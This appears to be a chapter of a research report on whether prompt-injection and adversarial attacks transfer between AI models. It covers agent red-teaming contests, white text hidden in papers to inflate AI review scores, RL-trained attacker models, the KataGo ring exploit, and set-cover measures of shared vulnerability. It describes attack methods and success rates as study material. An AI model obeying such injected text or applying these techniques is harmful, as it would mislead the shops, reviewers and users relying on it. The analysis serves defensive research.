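To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks on each model in each scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and two others, but left out the screen-based scenarios for models that could not read images.

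| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | more than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Only 44 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Opus, but they worked about as often on other companies' models as on Opus itself. They also succeeded much more often than the average attack in the collection. For example, 16% of all 2,679 attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with at least 44% of those that had succeeded against Opus. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and Gray Swan has published 95 of them that didn't work on any closed model.

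With only 44 attacks, each percentage for Opus's attacks has a margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 points. These attacks also came from the few scenarios in which anyone beat Opus, and every model may be easiest to beat in those scenarios. A fairer test would compare Opus's attacks with other attacks from the same scenarios.

The contest may also have exaggerated transfer. Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. Someone might have found a trick on Gemini and refined it until it also worked on Opus, so it would be no surprise if the refined version still worked on Gemini. A few skilled participants also had a large influence on the results. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so a single run is weak evidence about any one attack.

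One unusually versatile family of attacks consisted of 63 nearly identical texts that had succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. They presented the agent's situation as a simulation and the attacker's text as the simulation's controls. A single participant wrote all 63. The supplier could similarly reuse one trick in a listing, changing the details for each shop. But the researchers built this family from successful attacks only, so its size doesn't show how often the trick failed.

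### Why transfer looks one-sided

In the contest, attacks that beat resistant models usually worked on vulnerable ones, but not the other way round. Ball and colleagues saw the same pattern with gibberish suffixes, generating 10,000 for each of four small models. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. The suffixes that pushed the model's internal activity furthest from its state during a refusal tended to carry over.

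Simple arithmetic explains some of this asymmetry. For *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted text in copies of six websites, including Amazon and Gmail, from an existing test environment. The text was meant to make an agent click through to an attacker's site. They combined 18 tasks with 35 attack templates and ran all 630 combinations on six models. They did not adapt attacks from one model to another, so this test avoids a major problem with the contest.

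The attacks succeeded 13% of the time on GPT-5, the lowest rate, and 43% on DeepSeek-R1, the highest. Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1.

The percentages imply that 80 attacks beat GPT-5, 273 beat DeepSeek-R1, and 71 beat both:

- from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1: 71/80 = 89%
- from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5: 71/273 = 26%

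Both rates describe the same 71 attacks. The rate from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 could not have exceeded 80/273 = 29%, because only 80 attacks succeeded against GPT-5. A low rate of transfer to a resistant model therefore mostly reflects that model's general resistance to attacks.

The two models failed together more often than chance would produce. Of the attacks, 71 beat both models, compared with about 80 × 273/630 = 35 if their failures were unrelated. Some of the difference comes from the design of the attacks, because buttons worked much better than links on both models. Assuming that half the combinations used buttons, unrelated failures within each format would have produced about 47 attacks that beat both. That is still well below 71, though some tasks may also have been easier to attack on every model.

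A low attack success rate can reflect a model's limited ability rather than good security. Attacks on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick succeeded only 17% of the time, but the model completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks when it was not under attack. It may have avoided some attacks only because it failed at the task before encountering them.

### Swaying a judgment

The saucepan supplier needs to distort an agent's judgment about value, not make it click a strange button. Research on AI systems that review scientific papers comes closer to this case. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid white text in 100 conference submissions and asked three models to score the papers from 1 to 10. They refined the text for up to three rounds using one model's scores, then gave the best version to the other models.

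| Hidden text refined on | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score | DeepSeek-Chat's score | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden text | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.00 | 9.84 | 6.77 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 8.82 | 10.00 | 5.88 |
| GPT-5 | 9.12 | 9.78 | 7.96 |

Text refined on GPT-5 raised every reviewer's score by more than two points. Text refined on DeepSeek had almost no effect on GPT-5's score, though it worked well on Gemini. This resembles the pattern in the contest, but each reviewer's own model also rewrote the text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model being targeted from that of the model doing the writing. DeepSeek mostly wrote short, blunt commands, which GPT-5 tended not to follow, while GPT-5 wrote longer, more structured texts. If GPT-5 had refined the attacks on DeepSeek, they might have worked better on other models.

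The result is worrying for the kitchen shops because models aren't trained to refuse to give high scores or to order saucepans. But these texts gave the reviewers direct instructions, so the study doesn't test whether a product description that is only misleading would work on several models.

### Attackers that learn

Tests with fixed texts may understate the danger, since an attacker can also reuse what it learned from attacking one model against another. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built PIMiner, a system in which a language model attacks agents and keeps written notes on the strategies that work. *Agent Against Agent* reports that PIMiner compiled its notes by attacking GPT-5, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then used the notes against other models in 21 of the Gray Swan scenarios, allowing ten tries in each.

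PIMiner succeeded in 76.2% of the scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.9% against GPT-5.1, neither of which it had practised on. It succeeded in only one of 21 scenarios (4.8%) against Claude Opus 4.5, although it had practised on two other Claude models from the same developer.

The library explains only part of PIMiner's success. Wang and colleagues removed both the library and the notes that PIMiner makes while attacking a new target, and the average success rate on four unfamiliar models fell by 18 to 20 points. The library alone accounts for less than that. The remaining success came from the attacking model's own skill and its repeated attempts. The notes also helped a simpler attack program running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, raising its success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 14% to 52%.

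A study from September 2026 tested newer models. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, used reinforcement learning to train a small open-weight model to write prompt injections. For each practice case, the attacking model writes a batch of *K* injections, and training strengthens whatever distinguishes the successful ones from the failures. It learns nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. If each injection works with probability *s*, the chance that a batch is useful is:

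1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

With batches of eight, for example, a 5% success rate makes about a third of the batches useful. Attackers that trained directly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna or the more resistant GPT-5.6-Terra never succeeded, so none of their batches were useful.

Yin and colleagues trained one attacker on GPT-5-nano, then on Luna, then on Terra. On a benchmark of 560 cases, it beat Luna in 93.8% of cases and Terra in 45.0% within ten tries. An attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra beat Terra in only 1.6% of cases, and one that began with the easier GPT-4o-mini beat Luna in only 1.4%. Skills learned on a weak model were of little use against a much stronger one, but they could help an attacker learn to beat a model one step stronger.

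Yin and colleagues then tried the attacker trained on Terra against six models it had never encountered:

| Target | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with a defence against injections | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

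Before training, the same attacking model succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases on any of the six models, even with ten tries. The test included no Claude model. The attacker's success after training means that someone who learns to attack one strong model can reuse what they learned against other companies' models. It doesn't mean that one fixed text would work on all six, because the attacker wrote new injections for each case.

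An attacker's training may still work after the target model is upgraded. After more training on Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker succeeded against it in 82.3% of cases within ten tries. It also succeeded in 73.9% of cases against the newer Muse Spark 1.3, which it had not trained on, although Meta had reported that 1.3 was better at resisting injections.

### A limit on what carries over

All of these attacks use text that the target reads. An attacker who has a model's parameters can also directly alter its internal representations. Gupta and colleagues argue that attacks on inputs can transfer between models, but attacks on representations generally can't unless the models' representations are structured similarly.

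They begin with two simple networks that always give the same output. Let φ(*x*) be the first network's internal representation of input *x*, and *w* the weights that turn it into an output, *w*·φ(*x*). The second network uses the representation *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out:

(*Q*ᵀ*w*)·(*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w*·φ(*x*)

Any change to the input therefore affects both networks equally. But adding a disturbance δ to the representation changes the first network's output by *w*·δ and the second's by *w*·*Q*δ, which can be quite different. If *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions and δ is the most damaging disturbance of its size for the first network, its effect on the second averages zero. The typical size of that effect is about √(2/(π*H*)) times the effect on the first network, or about 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions.

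Real models differ in more complicated ways, but the experiments mostly fit the theory. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the pixels carried over well between classifiers, while changes to the internal layers mostly didn't. They also optimised 80 "soft prompts", lists of numbers that enter a language model directly in place of words. These rarely worked on separately trained models but carried over between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. The soft prompts were unreliable even on the models they were made for, which weakens this part of the evidence.

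The shops' supplier can't insert numbers into a hosted model anyway, so this limit protects the shops only from an attack they were unlikely to face. It could matter for product photos, though, because jailbreaks hidden in images rarely transfer between models, apparently for the same reason. A supplier who subtly altered the pixels of a saucepan photo might need a different photo for each model, while the same text might work on several. But text attacks don't always transfer either, since Hofer and colleagues' gibberish failed on GPT-5.

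### Buying a different model

Whether a firm gains from using a different model than its rival depends on which model is harder to attack. Suppose both firms use Qwen3 VL. In the contest's reruns, attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on it again roughly half the time, so an exploit found at one firm would seriously threaten the other. If the second firm had switched to Claude Opus 4.5, none of those attacks would have worked on it. But if both firms had started with Opus and one had switched to another model in the contest, the attacks that had beaten Opus would still have worked on the new model 44% to 81% of the time, and that firm would also have become vulnerable to many easier attacks.

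An attacker can take advantage of this by practising on the most resistant model it has the resources to attack, though this takes more work. At the contest's success rates, each success took about 200 attempts against Opus and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the earlier break-even calculation, practising on a resistant model raises both the cost of finding an exploit, *C*, and the share of other firms it hits, *t*. An attacker with hundreds of possible victims could justify the extra work, but one with only a few might settle for an exploit that works on one weak model.

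Requiring two models to agree may also help less than a firm expects. In Korgul and colleagues' test, 80 attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 128 against Claude Sonnet 3.7. If the two models' failures were unrelated, about 16 attacks would have succeeded against both, but 72 did. A firm that let an agent click only when both models' outputs called for it would have stopped 8 of the 80 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5. A second model with a different task, such as checking an order against a price list without access to the supplier's text, might stop more, but this experiment didn't test that.

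A different model is more useful against exploits that depend on one model's quirks. Hofer and colleagues' strings worked on larger Qwen models 22% to 36% of the time and almost never on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. A firm choosing a model for protection should therefore test it against new attacks as well as those that beat rival models, since it can resist the existing attacks merely because nobody has yet tried to attack it.

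## One exploit against several Go programs

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text, and some may have learned from each other's answers, so it is hard to tell why they share a weakness. Programs that play the board game Go are a simpler case. Separate teams built these competing programs, and the leading open-source ones learned mostly by playing against themselves. An exploit that researchers found against one of them, KataGo, also worked on at least five rivals.

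In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills all of an enemy group's liberties captures it and removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Learning by self-play

KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search program uses these numbers to explore promising sequences of moves before it chooses a move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

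KataGo learns by playing millions of games against itself. Training moves the network's move probabilities towards the moves favoured by the search, and its estimates of who will win towards the actual results. AlphaZero made this method famous, and competing Go programs use the same method or a similar one.

In idealised versions of self-play, a program can try any trick on itself and learn to stop it, and it provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But a real program practises only on the kinds of positions that its own play tends to produce, so it may not learn to stop exploits that rely on other positions.

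### A novice that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to play only against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply but had no access to the parameters, so the attack falls between white-box and black-box. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

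The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game while behind on points, which worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained another adversary. This one won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

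The adversary beats KataGo but is bad at Go. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked as a novice, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. Its wins must therefore come from a particular mistake that KataGo makes and people don't.

### The ring

The mistake involves groups of stones that form a closed ring. In a typical game, the adversary places a small group in an area that KataGo dominates. The group looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly builds a wall around the outside, trapping the ring between the wall and the small group. Finally, the adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which is enough to win the game.

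A person could easily stop this by capturing part of the wall or connecting the ring to other stones. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began the trap at move 20, and KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move until move 189. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

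The ring shape seems to cause the error. The researchers took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. KataGo's creator, David Wu, has suggested that the network counts liberties by passing totals from each stone to its neighbours. That works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the network may count the same liberties repeatedly and so overestimate the group's safety. Large rings are rare in self-play, so training did little to correct the error.

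More search makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it, because the search relies on the same network to decide which moves to explore. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

### Playing the rivals

Wang and colleagues then ran the adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other open-source programs that play better than any human. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert player, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. Pelrine's results against Leela Zero come from *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

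| Attacker | KataGo | Leela Zero | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | 97.3% of 1,000 games | 8 of 132 games (6.1%) | 5 of 142 games (3.5%) |
| Pelrine | 14 of 15 games | 6 of 9 games | no count |

The adversary won so few games against the two rivals that its true win rates could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. Even the low ends of these ranges are high for a novice, who should almost never beat either program. The wins are therefore good evidence of a shared flaw, although the adversary won much less often against these programs than against its original opponent.

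Pelrine's success fell much less. The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move against the adversary and 4,096 in the nine games against Pelrine. But Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits.

The 15 KataGo games were against an independently run bot, then the strongest available on its server. Pelrine beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two extra stones when he beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

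Other people have used the ring trick to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds the Chinese program Golaxy. FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source, so an attacker can practise on a free program and then beat one that outsiders can't download. These reports don't include the number of failed attempts, so they show only that the trick can work.

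### Why the idea travels better than the moves

The adversary used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, even when the opponent was Leela Zero, so its predictions were repeatedly wrong. In a comment on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, an experienced Go player suggested that the adversary had also memorised specific move sequences for setting up the ring. If the opponent departs from such a sequence, the adversary may be unable to complete the trap, while a person who understands it can find another way to build it.

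Wu similarly wrote in a forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, that the programs all make the same mistake about which groups are safe, though it is harder to provoke in some because they tend to play different moves.

An attack can therefore fail to transfer even when the systems share the weakness it exploits. If the researchers had tested only the adversary, they might have concluded that Leela Zero was about 94% safe. Tests that replay fixed prompt injections on other language models could mislead in the same way.

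The adversary didn't always transfer well between versions of KataGo either. It beat a much weaker early version less reliably than the strongest one. Wang and colleagues noticed this during training and suggest that the early version often makes unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, some of which save the group by chance. The result differs from the usual pattern with language models, where attacks that beat a resistant model tend to work on weaker ones.

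### Attempts to fix the flaw

From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training started from positions that contained the trap. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 of its games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after more training against the updated program, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

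Tseng and colleagues found that later versions of KataGo were vulnerable too. One new adversary won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023, and another won 56% against the version from May 2024, even at 65,536 visits. They also found an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. An adversary that exploited this mistake won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

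They next tried nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. This made attacks take more computing but did not remove the flaw. With moderate search, KataGo usually beat the adversaries it had already faced, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

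Wu offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research. Fights around rings come in an enormous number of varieties, depending on such things as the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and the liberties on each side. Each adversary finds only one or two varieties that work, so training against it leaves the others unexplored. The varieties look much alike to a person, but KataGo doesn't seem to learn a general rule for them all.

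Competing firms may therefore need little computing to defend against one known exploit, but still share the underlying weakness. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took much less computing than finding it. Over the nine rounds of training, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. But an attacker who finds a new variety of the exploit could try it on every program that has the flaw.

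### A program with a different kind of network

The programs vulnerable to the exploit all used convolutional networks, though for the closed-source ones this is only probable. These networks process the board in small neighbourhoods and pass information outwards step by step, which fits Wu's account of the counting error. If that design caused the flaw, a rival program with a different design might not be vulnerable.

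Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program on a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. Their self-play training was close to KataGo's. The program won two of three games against professionals, and at 32,768 visits it played at roughly the level of the best humans.

The original adversary, which had trained only on KataGo, beat the new transformer program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer program, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Only the 2.5% figure measures how well the attack transfers from KataGo, because the adversary had trained against its target before the second test. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine also beat the transformer program with a ring.

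This experiment comes closer to isolating a cause than most of the tests on language models, because the researchers changed the network and kept most of the training the same. It rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, since playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions, but they didn't train a strong program by another method to check. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might expose such exploits.

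Combining the two designs may help a little. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that interleaves convolutional and transformer layers and tests how well it recognises circular patterns. Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of this kind was more robust than a similar-sized convolutional network on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable.

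KataGo has since released transformer networks. In *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the analysis service AI Sensei says these networks misread fewer complicated fights, but it doesn't mention rings. No published test seems to show whether the exploit works against them.

### From Go boards to shops

The Go programs show that rivals can share an exploitable weakness without sharing weights, and that a different network design may not protect them. The three kitchen shops could therefore buy models from three developers and still all misjudge the same kind of listing, if the developers' training methods left the same gap. But the ring trick is only one exploit, and it became famous partly because it worked on so many programs, so it can't show how often an exploit against one program works on others.

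The adversary also had the advantage of playing about a million training games against a copy of KataGo that never changed. A saucepan supplier could practise this way on a downloaded open-weight model, but a hosted model's developer might notice the attempts and close the account or update the model.

Nobody steps in during a Go game, either. Once KataGo starts to lose its ring of stones, no developer blocks the adversary and no manager has to approve the next move. Under the rules of Go, every program also sees the whole board, whereas rival shops' agents may see different parts of a listing.

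In other respects, Go should be easier to defend. The adversary can only place a stone or pass, while a supplier can write anything. KataGo is also far better at Go than any person and was trained to win against hostile opponents. Tseng and colleagues argue that if Go programs can't be made robust under these conditions, robustness will probably be harder to achieve in less orderly settings. That is a reasonable worry about the models, but their experiments included no safeguard outside the model, such as a shop's purchase limit.

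## Measuring how alike a whole population of models fails

An insurer that covers every online kitchen shop would want to know how many exploits it takes to hit most of them. That number can't be worked out from tests of transfer between pairs of models, because the same average transfer rate can come from one weakness that half the market shares or from many weaknesses that overlap only slightly. Most of the evidence on whole populations of models concerns ordinary mistakes, which are easy to count. In October 2026, researchers also proposed a way to count attacks.

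### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It reports the average across pairs of models on two public leaderboards. On the first, which covers 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On the second, which covers 349 models and where most questions have ten options, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random.

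More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer went with 2.2 percentage points more agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points. The oddest pair was Google's Text Unicorn and an early version of Writer's Palmyra, which gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. (Bruckner's fingerprints later matched a newer Palmyra model to Qwen.)

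Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with ten options, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/9 = 81.1% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.47. (The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.) Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

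These averages over pairs don't show how often every model fails at once. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) counted 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models it studied missed, sometimes with the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms ranked the same applicants with randomly chosen models and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not all be due to error.

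### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Models can fail together without having a flaw in common, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the chance of a joint failure as:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. Suppose half of all supplier listings never mislead either model, and each listing in the other half has an independent 20% chance of misleading each model. Each model then fails on 10% of listings, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both fail on 1%. In fact, both fail on ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%.

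Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added question difficulty to the baseline for the same two leaderboards. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the method classifies the affected questions as hard. OpenAI's models looked unrelated when analysed alone, but the resemblance reappeared once other companies' models were added. On the larger leaderboard, some clustering remained, and it followed the models' developers and families rather than the subject of the questions.

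Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any set of answers look independent, so there is no single correct amount of excess correlation. This may not matter to the insurer, which pays three claims if a listing misleads all three shops' agents, whether the listing is hard for every model or the models share a flaw. The distinction matters more to a shop considering switching models, since switching won't help much if the listing is hard for every model.

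### Forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs, and it hardly changed when questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training were left out. Spiro concludes that the three models work like one oracle with some noise.

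That conclusion is too strong, because the same outcome enters both errors and makes them correlate even if the forecasts are worthless. Suppose two forecasters name random probabilities between 0 and 1 for events that happen half the time. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is:

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

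A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence.

### Programs that fail the same tests

Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programmers, whose programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many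 of the programs contained the same geometric mistake, using the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures and was easy to outvote. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and 32% of the groups still failed on some inputs. The experiment also covered only one programming task.

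*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 tasks and twelve models. If one program fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, they would share 4 × 5/10 = 2 failures on average if their failures were independent. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs for a task shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved 24% of that gain.

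In this study, stronger models failed less like other models, whereas on exam questions they failed more alike. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that stronger models avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share. Multiple-choice tests may also overstate how similarly strong models fail. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong options are closer to correct than others, so two strong models may both rule out the implausible options and choose the same plausible wrong one.

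Voting among models can be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### From mistakes to attacks

Models that make the same mistakes on an exam aren't necessarily vulnerable to the same attacks. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compared the vulnerabilities of five models directly by dividing possible prompts into a grid of types and recording which types broke each model. For each pair of models, 48% to 69% of the prompt types that broke at least one model broke both. The largest overlap was between Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which come from different companies. The three Claude models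 overlapped with one another no more than they did with Llama and Mistral. The paper's counts of grid cells don't add up to its stated total, so the exact figures may be wrong.

By contrast, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even models trained the same way can have different weaknesses. Neither study counts how many attacks it would take to break every model.

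### Counting the attacks

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that does. They start with one request and a limit on how far an attacker may alter it. For a pool of *M* models and a target share *c*, systemic adversarial robustness is:

SAR(*c*) = (1/*M*) × the smallest number of attacks that together break at least *cM* models

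If no set of attacks reaches the target, the value is 1. A low value means that a few attacks are enough.

Suppose that, in a pool of six models, attack *x* breaks models 1, 2 and 3, attack *y* breaks 3 and 4, and attack *z* breaks 4, 5 and 6. Together, *x* and *z* break all six, so the value for the whole pool is 2/6. Either one alone breaks half the pool, so the value for half is 1/6. Attack *y* doesn't change these values, because *x* already breaks model 3 and *z* already breaks model 4.

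Now suppose the four available attacks break models 1, 2 and 3; 1, 2 and 4; 1, 2 and 5; and 1, 2 and 6. The best attack still breaks half the pool, and every model is still vulnerable to at least one attack, so neither the best attack's success rate nor tests of single models would distinguish this pool from the first. But the attacker now needs all four attacks to break all six models, and the value is 4/6.

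The measure counts every model equally, however many customers it has. If model 1 served 60% of the kitchen shops and each of the others 8%, attack *x* would reach 76% of the shops and *z* only 24%, although each attack breaks three models. An insurer would have to weight the models by use.

Finding the smallest number of attacks is a version of the set-cover problem, a standard problem in computer science. Each attack is treated as the set of models it breaks, and the task is to cover enough of the pool with the fewest sets. No known method solves every large case quickly. Six models would be few enough to work through by hand, given a list of attacks and the models each one breaks. Researchers don't have that list because they learn which models an attack breaks only by running it, and there are far too many possible attacks to try.

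Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy procedure. It searches for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, sets the broken models aside, and repeats the search on the rest until it reaches the target. If an attack on all the remaining models breaks none of them, the procedure attacks them one at a time and drops any it can't break.

In the first example this procedure finds the right answer, choosing *x* and *z* in either order. But if a fourth attack broke models 2, 3, 4 and 5, the procedure would choose that one first because it breaks the most models. It would then need *x* for model 1 and *z* for model 6, for a total of three attacks when two are enough.

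A theorem limits this kind of error. Let *k*\* be the true minimum, *k̂* the number the procedure finds, and τ the number of models to break. Let α be the quality of the search: at each step, it finds an attack that breaks at least a share α of the number of remaining models that the best possible attack would break. Then:

*k*\* ≤ *k̂* ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) × *k*\*

For six models and a perfect search (α = 1), the factor is 2.79. If the true answer is two attacks, the procedure could return as many as five, so the theorem's guarantee is weak for a pool this small.

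It also doesn't account for attacks that the search misses, because nobody can observe α. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that no efficient search can guarantee even a low value of α in general. Their results are therefore upper bounds on the number of attacks needed, and a more skilful attacker might need fewer. A lower result after a change to the models could mean that they share more weaknesses, or only that this search now works better on them.

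### What happened after distillation

Angell and colleagues found that training a model on a teacher's outputs makes its internal representations more like the teacher's. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then tested whether training several models on one teacher's outputs makes the pool easier to jailbreak. One pool contained five Qwen models and one Llama model, and another contained eight models from five developers. They trained each pool on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, then from Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage they searched for attacks, which are texts that make the models comply with a harmful request when added to it. The table shows the average number of attacks needed per request.

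| Pool and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus 4.6 outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, break all | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models, break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, break all | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
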